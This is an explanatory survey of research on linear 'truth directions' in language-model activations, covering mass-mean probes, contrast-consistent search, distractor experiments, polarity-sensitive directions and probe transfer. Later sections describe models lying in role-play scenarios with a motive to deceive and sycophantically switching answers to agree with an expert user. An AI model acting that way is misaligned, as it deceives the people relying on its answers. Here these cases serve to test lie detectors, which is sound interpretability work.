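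Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1). Every true statement scores 1 along this direction and every false one scores −1, whatever s is. This classifies every statement correctly, but the direction is 45 degrees away from the one in which a point moves when its statement changes from false to true. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the model's truth direction.

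When the test statements came from the training dataset, the researchers corrected the mass-mean probe for how the points vary within each group, which amounts to whitening the points before measuring along θ. On other datasets, they used θ without the correction. They proved that if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, the corrected probe gives the same boundary as logistic regression.

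In the two larger models, the mass-mean probe classified statements about as accurately as the alternatives, including contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. The pattern seems to hold in newer models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and a similar linear method were the most accurate, and that the difference of means was reasonably close.

### From numbers to Spanish

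Testing a probe on another topic is more demanding. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever training method the researchers used.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this kind of success could be explained by wording alone. He trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words, without using a language model. Within the number datasets, these classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate. This is because ninety-eight, for example, is larger than 43 of the other 44 numbers, so a statement beginning "ninety-eight is larger" is almost always true. A high probe score within those datasets is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects truth. On the city statements, the classifiers did no better than chance.

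Wording also failed to transfer to other topics, as the first two rows show. The models' scores come from the mass-mean probes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| City statements and their negations | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| City statements | Negated city statements | 35% | 75% | 37% |
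| "Larger" comparisons | "Smaller" comparisons | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first row is the best evidence in the study that truth has a shared direction, since number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have almost nothing in common except that the statements are true or false. The last two rows show how easily a probe can learn something other than truth. The 13B probe scored 7%, so it gave the wrong answer almost every time, as we'd expect if the two axes point in opposite directions.

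Training on both a statement and its opposite helps because the second feature cancels out when the statements are averaged. In the Paris table, the two true statements average to (t, 0) and the two false ones to (−t, 0), so the difference of means points only along the truth direction.

A larger model didn't always help. The probe trained on plain city statements scored 37% on negations in the 70B model, compared with 75% in the 13B model. This may be partly because the researchers chose a different layer for each model, and the angle between the axes changes with depth.

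Marks and Tegmark also centred their data before probing and used no offset, so these tests concern only the direction, not where the boundary lies. Their results don't show that one fixed boundary divides true from false statements across topics.

### Truth or likely text

True statements are often more probable as text than false ones. For the Spanish translations, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability that the 70B model gave the statement. A probe could score well on these translations by measuring how probable the text is.

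Negated statements help to distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.89. A probe that correctly classifies both plain and negated statements about translations can't be measuring probability alone.

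Marks and Tegmark added a direct control using 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token according to LLaMA-13B. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the plain Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements are less probable. So the larger models linearly represent something related to truth beyond the plausibility of the text. However, the statements were all uncontroversial, and the researchers say they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

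### Changing the answers

To test whether a truth direction affects the models' answers, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two labelled Spanish translations and then a third to judge. They added the truth direction to the vectors at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one, and recorded how the answer changed.

Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the probability of answering TRUE minus that of answering FALSE. For false statements, the score is

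(D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, a change that raises D for false statements to 0.42 scores 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The score for making true statements look false works the same way in reverse.

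| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| City statements | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City statements and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
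| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Both number comparisons | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

On the 13B model, the difference of means was far more effective than logistic regression, although both classified the translations about equally well. The size of the change may explain part of this. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score on that direction's probe as the average true statement. For the difference of means, the scaled vector is μ₊ − μ₋ itself. In any other direction it is shorter, because its length is that of μ₊ − μ₋ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The gap between the methods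 was much smaller in the 70B model.

In the last row, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text had a large effect on the 13B model, larger than that of the direction learned from number comparisons, even though its probe was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. The researchers tested the interventions only on plain Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide. The interventions therefore show that these directions influence the model's answers, but the transfer tests are better evidence that the directions concern truth.

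### Separable, and sometimes clustered

Of the three claims about activation space, the study establishes linear separability for short, uncontroversial statements in the 13B and 70B models. It also shows that directions learned from one topic can separate true from false statements on another and can change the models' answers.

Marks and Tegmark's plots are evidence of clusters only among statements that share a template. They identified these clusters by eye, without running a clustering algorithm on the vectors or measuring how tight the groups were. They also subtracted each dataset's average before plotting several datasets together. Without this step, statements about cities and statements about numbers would have been some distance apart whatever their truth values. A plot of centred data therefore can't show whether a true statement about Baghdad is closer to a true statement about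 numbers or to a false statement about Baghdad.

The study doesn't establish the distance claim, and the statements that grouped by their last word, by "eighty" or by template count against it.

### Why true statements might separate from false ones

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that keeping track of truth helps a model predict the next token, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a writer has already called the moon landing a hoax, "flat" becomes a more likely ending for "and the Earth is".

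They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Only about 2% of events were labelled as certain not to have happened, but two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because such labels usually record what the article says about an event, so a true report that a minister did not resign could count as a "false" event.

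Their main evidence is a transformer with one layer, trained on sequences such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ, both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. Once the model has memorised the facts, knowing whether the first answer is correct helps it predict the second. With many possible answers, the average saving in prediction loss is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

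This is 1 bit if half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

In the simplest version of the model, training makes the contributions of a country and its capital cancel out. "France" adds Paris − France to the vector and "Paris" adds France − Paris, so the sum is zero. The false pair "France, Rome" instead gives Paris − France + Italy − Rome, and "Italy, Paris" gives the opposite. The average of these two false pairs is therefore zero, the same as for a true pair, so no flat boundary can separate true pairs from false ones.

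The next step, *layer normalisation*, makes true and false pairs separable by rescaling every vector to the same length. Suppose each vector also has a fixed component of 1. A true pair's vector has no other nonzero components, so its length is 1. A false pair's vector has four leftover components of size 1 as well, so its length is √5. After rescaling to length 1, the fixed component is 1 for true pairs and about 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can tell them apart perfectly.

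Distance gives a different result even in this idealised case. Two false pairs with no country or capital in common are 1.26 apart, but each is only 1.05 from a true pair, so the false statements don't form a cluster.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained all parts of a one-layer model on sequences of which 99% were true, and it learned in two phases. The model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 training batches. Truth became linearly separable quite suddenly, and only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised answer after a false pair. Small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on paired English sentences with matching truth values, followed the same pattern.

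The explanation partly fits larger models. Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the difference of means at layer 11 tended to bring that probability back up.

In Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public, memorisation also rose quickly at first, but the second phase was more gradual. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, while a probe's AUROC for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The separation built up over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that normalisation created it. Large models therefore probably use some other mechanism, even if they learn it because true statements tend to occur together.

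## Searching for truth without labels

The probes for LLaMA-2 learned from labelled statements, so they could find a truth direction even if truth had little effect on distances. If truth were the main division in activation space, a method without truth labels should find it too. The best-known method of this kind is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to recover knowledge from a model's activations even when its answers are wrong and people can't check them, since human labels would then be unreliable.

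### A yes version and a no version

CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the language model and take the last token's activation vector for each.
3. Subtract the average yes vector from every yes vector, and the average no vector from every no vector. Call the results z⁺ and z⁻.
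4. Train a linear probe, without labels, so that its two answers for each question add up to one and aren't both one half.

Without step 3, the vectors would form two clusters, one for each ending, and the probe could satisfy step 4 just by detecting the last word.

The probe turns each vector into a probability, p⁺ for the yes version and p⁻ for the no version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

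(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second part, the confidence term, penalizes outputting 0.5 for everything.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the yes version of the statement about cats and 0.2 to the no version. The loss is 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05, compared with 0.25 if both answers were 0.5. The probe's estimate of the probability that cats are mammals is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85.

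If the probe gave 0.2 to the yes version and 0.9 to the no version, the loss would still be 0.05, but the probability would be 0.15. The loss is therefore the same whether a high output means true or false. Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy under both readings and reported the higher one, which uses a small amount of information from the labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers, still includes CCS and uses labelled examples to choose between the readings.

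### What the method compares

The final probability is above one half exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. For a linear probe with weights w, this means

w·(z⁺ − z⁻) > 0

CCS therefore classifies each question by the difference between its own two versions. It never measures the distance between statements about different things.

For the four invented statements about Paris and Tokyo, subtracting each city's "Japan" statement from its "France" statement gives (0, 2) for Paris and (0, −2) for Tokyo. The subtraction cancels the topic component, which put the cities 20 apart, and leaves only the truth component. Yet each statement's nearest neighbour still has the opposite truth value.

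So CCS can succeed completely even if true statements don't form a cluster. Failure would be more informative, because if truth isn't the main difference left after the topic cancels out, it is unlikely to be the main division among the statements themselves.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They compared it with *zero-shot prompting*, in which the model answers each question without seeing any examples. They calibrated the prompting so that each of the two possible answers came up half the time, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

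| Model | Zero-shot prompting | CCS | PCA on pair differences | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS beat prompting by four points on average, but by about two points without T5. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets.

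CCS probes also worked across topics. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. In another test, the researchers began each prompt with a series of questions and absurd answers. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt itself may have lowered the model's accuracy. This weakens the result as evidence of hidden knowledge.

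The PCA column is the most relevant to clusters. PCA classifies each question by the sign of its difference along the first principal component. It doesn't use the rule that probabilities add up to one, yet it scores within about a point of CCS, so most of CCS's success seems to come from forming the pairs rather than from the loss.

### How well random probes do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, included probes with random weights as a baseline, following an earlier replication by Fabien Roger. Roger tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. On some of the easier datasets, random probes averaged about 75% accuracy. CCS did better, but its lead over random probes was much smaller than its lead over chance (50%).

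Random probes can perform this well because forming pairs removes much of the other variation between inputs. In the Paris and Tokyo example, almost any direction puts (0, 2) and (0, −2) on opposite sides of zero, so a random probe gets both questions right once we choose the better of the two readings.

Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds, so CCS doesn't identify a unique truth direction. But the twenty probes needn't represent twenty different properties, because two probes that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions. Removing a single direction, the difference between the averages of true and false inputs, reduced the accuracy of later probes to about chance.

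CCS's probabilities were less impressive than its accuracy. On new questions, its loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4. CCS could therefore classify questions correctly without giving consistent probabilities, even though consistency was the reason to expect it to find truth.

### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, and let

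p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to one, and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. For example, h could be 1 when a question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so this probe answers yes. "Is snow white?" has 11, so it answers no. The probe has zero loss even though its answers don't depend on what the questions mean.

A second theorem starts from any existing probe. For any set of questions, we can replace both p⁺ and p⁻ with one minus their values, which reverses the probe's answers. The consistency term doesn't change, because the replacement only flips the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1. The confidence term also stays the same if it treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, as it does after the researchers' correction to the original loss. Every possible set of answers therefore has a probe with the same loss as the existing one.

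The theorems prove that these probes exist, but they don't prove that the probes can be linear or that training will find them. Requiring a probe to be linear restricts it little when the training set is small, because a linear probe can then fit almost any feature of the set. Which feature it learns depends on how training works and which features stand out in the activations.

### Banana, shed and Alice

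To see what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, pairs of prompts about film reviews. Both prompts in a pair contained the same review, followed by a claim that it was positive in one and negative in the other. The researchers added "Banana" to both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest.

PCA and k-means, applied to the pair differences, now separated the prompts by the added word and did no better than chance on the reviews. CCS's results depended on its random starting weights, and many of the 50 runs predicted the added word perfectly. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still present.

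In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. One version of each pair agrees with Alice and the other disagrees, so agreement with Alice satisfies the loss just as truth does. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce the same effect.

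Another test left out Alice's opinion on the text in question. In the examples, Alice labelled texts correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained mostly accurate.

These experiments show that a probe trained with labels can easily detect truth even when truth isn't the main difference within pairs. They don't measure how often CCS fails in ordinary use, because prompts in real datasets don't end at random in "Banana" or "Shed".

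### Removing the distraction

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that "Banana" can matter even though it appears in both versions, because the added word can change the effect of the other words. Suppose that, in one direction, the positive and negative versions differ by 3 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 1 when it ends in "Shed". The average difference is 2. Subtracting the averages leaves 1 for every "Banana" pair and −1 for every "Shed" pair, so this direction now separates the pairs according to the added word.

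Their remedy is to form groups first and subtract the averages within each group. The remaining difference in the example is then zero for both words. To find the groups without labels, they average the two vectors in each pair, which should cancel truth, and run a clustering algorithm that uses Euclidean distance. They also rescale the vectors within each group. The results for Mistral-7B were:

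| Distraction | CCS | CCS with grouping | PCA | PCA with grouping | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

This substantial improvement suggests that such failures come partly from how the data is prepared. Laurito and colleagues also found the distractions generally weaker than Farquhar's group had reported. In Mistral-7B, only a few ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, though most did no better than chance on the reviews.

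The remedy is also evidence about distance, because it works when prompts that share a distracting word or opinion lie close enough together for an algorithm to group them. If the prompts had clustered by whether they were true or false instead, the researchers would have had no distraction to remove.

### Better prompts and stricter rules

Wording the prompt differently can help too. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims, some based on common misconceptions. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt, 73% when the prompt asked for literal, careful answers, and 76% when it presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. Grouping changed these scores by at most one percentage point. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with all three prompts, so the better prompts made truth easier to find without labels rather than adding readable information about it.

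This only partly fixes the method, because choosing a prompt by its accuracy requires labels. It is also unclear whether a probe trained on Professor Smith's answers detects what the model represents as true or what it predicts the professor would say.

Another possibility is to add rules that truth must obey, as a later method, VINC-S, does by requiring paraphrases to get the same score. Farquhar and colleagues expect such rules to exclude features like "Banana" but not the beliefs of a character, since a consistent character would give the same answer to a paraphrase. Collin Burns had suggested that a model would have few features of this kind, so people could check them one by one. Farquhar's group disagree, arguing that a model predicts internet text better if it keeps track of what many different groups believe. Their argument is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how many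 such features a model has.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use an extra rule to check probes instead of training them. They pair a safe claim with a harmful one, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and compare the four scores. One of their measures is the *contradiction index*:

p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no)

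If the probe's "yes" scores are 0.92 for the safe claim and 0.14 for the harmful one, and its "no" scores are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is about 0.20. If every score is 0.5, the index is 0.5. In a test of 16 models, replacing "not" with a meaningless string made the scores worse only in models that had represented the two kinds of claim consistently. This suggests that the good scores depended on "not". But the method isn't meant to improve accuracy, and harmful versus safe isn't the same distinction as false versus true.

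A different approach has produced larger gains. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model's own predictions. The method scored 77% on mathematics problems, 91% on questions about common misconceptions and 68% on the Alpaca benchmark. CCS scored 67%, 63% and 53%, even with the best layer chosen for each benchmark. These gains show that labels aren't always necessary, but the gains aren't evidence about where true statements lie in activation space.

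### Why the largest difference usually wins

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested how much each term of the CCS loss contributes to accuracy. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS was accurate. Average accuracy was still between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term.

The consistency term is easy to satisfy along any direction where the vectors hardly vary, because both probabilities then stay near one half. The confidence term pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, which favours directions with large variation. CCS therefore tends to find large differences within pairs, whether or not they concern truth. As with the easy and hard questions in the small networks, a feature's share of the variance needn't reflect how well the model represents it.

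Schouten and Bloem propose a replacement that needs no random starting weights. In one version, they look for the direction v, of length 1, that makes the average of

(v·z⁺)(v·z⁻)

as negative as possible. For the four city statements, this average is −1 along the truth axis and 100 along the topic axis, so the method chooses truth. It performed about as well as CCS, and it also ranks the other directions, which shows whether one stands out.

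Each question in the COPA dataset describes an event, such as a bar closing, and the task is to pick which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect. CCS averaged only 59% on it. Two directions stood out. The researchers looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the top direction mostly separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Nobody had added a distraction to this dataset, so the result is better evidence than "Banana" that a label-free search can go wrong on ordinary data.

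### Where truth ranks among the differences

Even when truth is easy to find within pairs, it isn't always the largest difference. Schouten and Bloem applied PCA to the pair differences at two tokens, the answer word and the full stop after it:

| Dataset | First component, answer word | First component, full stop | Most accurate component, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 99% | 51% | Second (97%) |
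| Number comparisons | 100% | 56% | Fourth (94%) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | Second (92%) |
| Spanish translations | 98% | 99% | First (99%) |

At the answer word, the largest difference within pairs was almost exactly the difference between true and false. One token later, the largest difference was nearly useless for telling true from false in three of the four datasets, and someone without labels would have had no obvious reason to choose the second or fourth component instead.

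These results support the claim that, for clear-cut questions and at the right token, the differences between yes and no versions can divide into two groups according to which answer is true. Subtraction removes whatever the two versions share. The original vectors divide first by whether they end in "yes" or "no", and the pair averages can divide by a stray word. CCS and its variants therefore don't show that true statements form a cluster in activation space, and the need for so much preparation suggests that truth usually isn't the main division in that space.

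## One truth direction or several

CCS needs only the difference between a statement and its own opposite. A probe trained with labels has a harder task, because it needs one direction that works for many different statements. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes of this kind, which were small neural networks, on a language model's activation vectors to tell true statements from false ones about five topics, such as cities and animals. The probes also did well on a sixth topic that they hadn't been trained on. But nearly all the statements were affirmative, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", so the probes could have learned something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

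### Probes that fail on negations

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for the 60-layer LLaMA-30B. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Probe learned from | Tested on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
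|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements, other topics | Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Affirmative statements, other topics | Negated scientific facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| All affirmative statements and negated company statements | Negated scientific facts | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Affirmative statements, other topics | Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Affirmative statements, other topics | Negated company statements | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
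| All affirmative statements and negated scientific facts | Negated company statements | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

The probes trained only on affirmative statements did worse than guessing in five of six tests on negations. A score of 37% is still informative, because reversing every answer would raise it to 63%. Adding negations from another topic helped only a little, even though the training data then included the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data.

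Their choice of layers may explain part of the failure. They measured only in the last nine layers, but in LLaMA-2 true and false statements separated well before the end of the network. The extra training data also included negations on only one topic. Neither explains, however, why the probes tended to reverse their answers.

### A direction that reverses with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions. They write the activation vector of a statement from dataset i as approximately

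μᵢ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μᵢ is the dataset's average vector. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general truth direction* t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The *polarity-sensitive direction* t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

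Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), and leave out the average:

| Statement | Position | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained on only the two affirmative statements points along (1, 2), the direction from the false statement to the true one. It classifies both correctly but gets both negations wrong, because the true negation scores −3 and the false one scores 3. If the probe is trained on all four statements, the polarity-sensitive part averages out, leaving the direction (1, 0), which separates all four correctly.

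Marks and Tegmark's suggestion about city and country names gives the same arithmetic. Whether Paris and France are associated depends on truth and negation in the same way that τp does, so we can't tell from the equation whether t_P reflects grammar or association. The general direction is the more important finding because nothing guarantees it exists. Without it, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would both be at (0, 2), and no probe could distinguish them.

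Bürger and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3-8B with statements about six topics and the negations of those statements. They fitted the two directions to all topics but one and measured how well each ranked true statements above false ones in the remaining topic. The general direction had AUROCs close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had AUROCs close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers also found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families.

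*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction had 0.954 on negated ones. Using data with both affirmative and negated statements but no truth labels, Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which matching true and false statements differed most. It was almost parallel to the polarity-sensitive direction (a cosine of 0.959) and far from the general one (0.157). We would expect this from the Paris example, where true and false versions differ by 4 along the polarity-sensitive axis and by only 2 along the general one.

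### What two directions leave out

To see whether two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average activation, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately within each dataset. Two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, and adding statements with "and" or "or", or German translations, didn't produce a clear third component. But in the original activation vectors, the same two components explained only about 10% of the variance.

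The general truth direction accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, so a difference in truth raises the average squared distance between two of these statements by at most about 22%, using the same formula as for the easy and hard questions. Most of the distance comes from other things, such as topic and wording.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may still need a different cut-off for each topic. The general direction ranked every true city statement above every false one, with an AUROC of 1, but a detector built on it misclassified about 200 city statements. Almost all of these were false statements that it labelled true, because the cut-off it had learned from other topics was wrong for cities.

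Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activation vectors and trained a new probe. True and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, but the probe no longer worked on other topics. So the model also has features that correlate with truth in only one topic.

The researchers then tested their detector on lies the model told while playing roles, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Although the detector had been trained only on simple factual statements, it correctly classified 94% of 104 replies that were clearly lies or clearly honest, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But the model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to and was honest otherwise, so a detector could do well by recognising the motive rather than the lie. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with a motive to lie. The detector classified 82% of these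 correctly on average, which is encouraging, but six replies are too few to establish which of the two it recognises.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested many more kinds of statement on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They began with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true or acceptable item |
|---|---|
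| Definitional | A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information |

The false versions differed from the true ones in various ways, such as an added "not", a changed number or a wrong name, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting one kind of edit. Linear probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. The probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

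The researchers then tested *sycophantic lying*, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its normal answers. They asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to that answer. For comparison, they used the same question and biography but had the user favour the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't find the lies just by detecting agreement.

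The other test used an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, followed by a true or false statement. Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies here because they go against what the user asked for.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did barely better than chance on both tests, with AUROCs of about 0.55. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitions, and one trained on the dishonest-person prompts had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance.

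A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, so Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general direction. In the Paris example, for example, a probe trained on affirmative statements fails on negations, and one trained on negations would fail on affirmative statements, but the direction (1, 0) works for both. The researchers' *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* is that a model has some directions that work across all domains, some that work in a few, and some that work in only one.

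The direction found by joint training is less clearly a truth direction. In the dishonest-person test, the labels are the opposite of the truth, so a probe that detected only truth would have an AUROC near 0. A probe that succeeds on both that test and ordinary facts must detect something closer to whether the model is being honest in its current situation.

### Why some probes transfer

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights. In Ying and colleagues' data, this was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs whose probes transferred almost perfectly. Across all pairs, plain cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well one domain's probe worked on another (R² = 0.56). A different measure explained 98%:

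cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Ying and colleagues call this *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*. It is the ordinary cosine between w_A and w_B after we whiten the activation vectors and adjust the weights to keep the probes' scores the same.

The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe gives a vector x the score w·x, and the variance of that score over the test data is wᵀΣw. The top of the fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores. If probe B was trained on the test domain and ranks the statements there almost perfectly, probe A will usually do well when its scores are strongly and positively correlated with B's.

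Plain cosine can miss this because it also counts weights in directions where the data hardly vary. Suppose activation vectors have two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probes' weights are (1, 10) and (1, −10). The plain cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or −0.98, which suggests the probes are nearly opposite. But the large weights multiply a coordinate that barely changes. The weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, so the two probes give almost the same scores. Variation in real data is also uneven, with fewer than 100 directions carrying most of it in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

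In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer, while plain cosine explained between 1% and 55%. Nearly perpendicular probe weights are therefore weak evidence that truth has separate directions in different tasks. But we can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will fail on an unfamiliar kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

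### A shared readout or a shared feature

Joint training can succeed even if a model has no general truth direction, so its success doesn't establish that one exists. Suppose a model stores truth about geography on one axis and truth about arithmetic on another. True geography statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true arithmetic statements are at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). A probe trained only on geography gives every arithmetic statement a score of 0, so it does no better than guessing on arithmetic. A probe trained on both subjects can learn the weights (1, 1), which classify every statement correctly.

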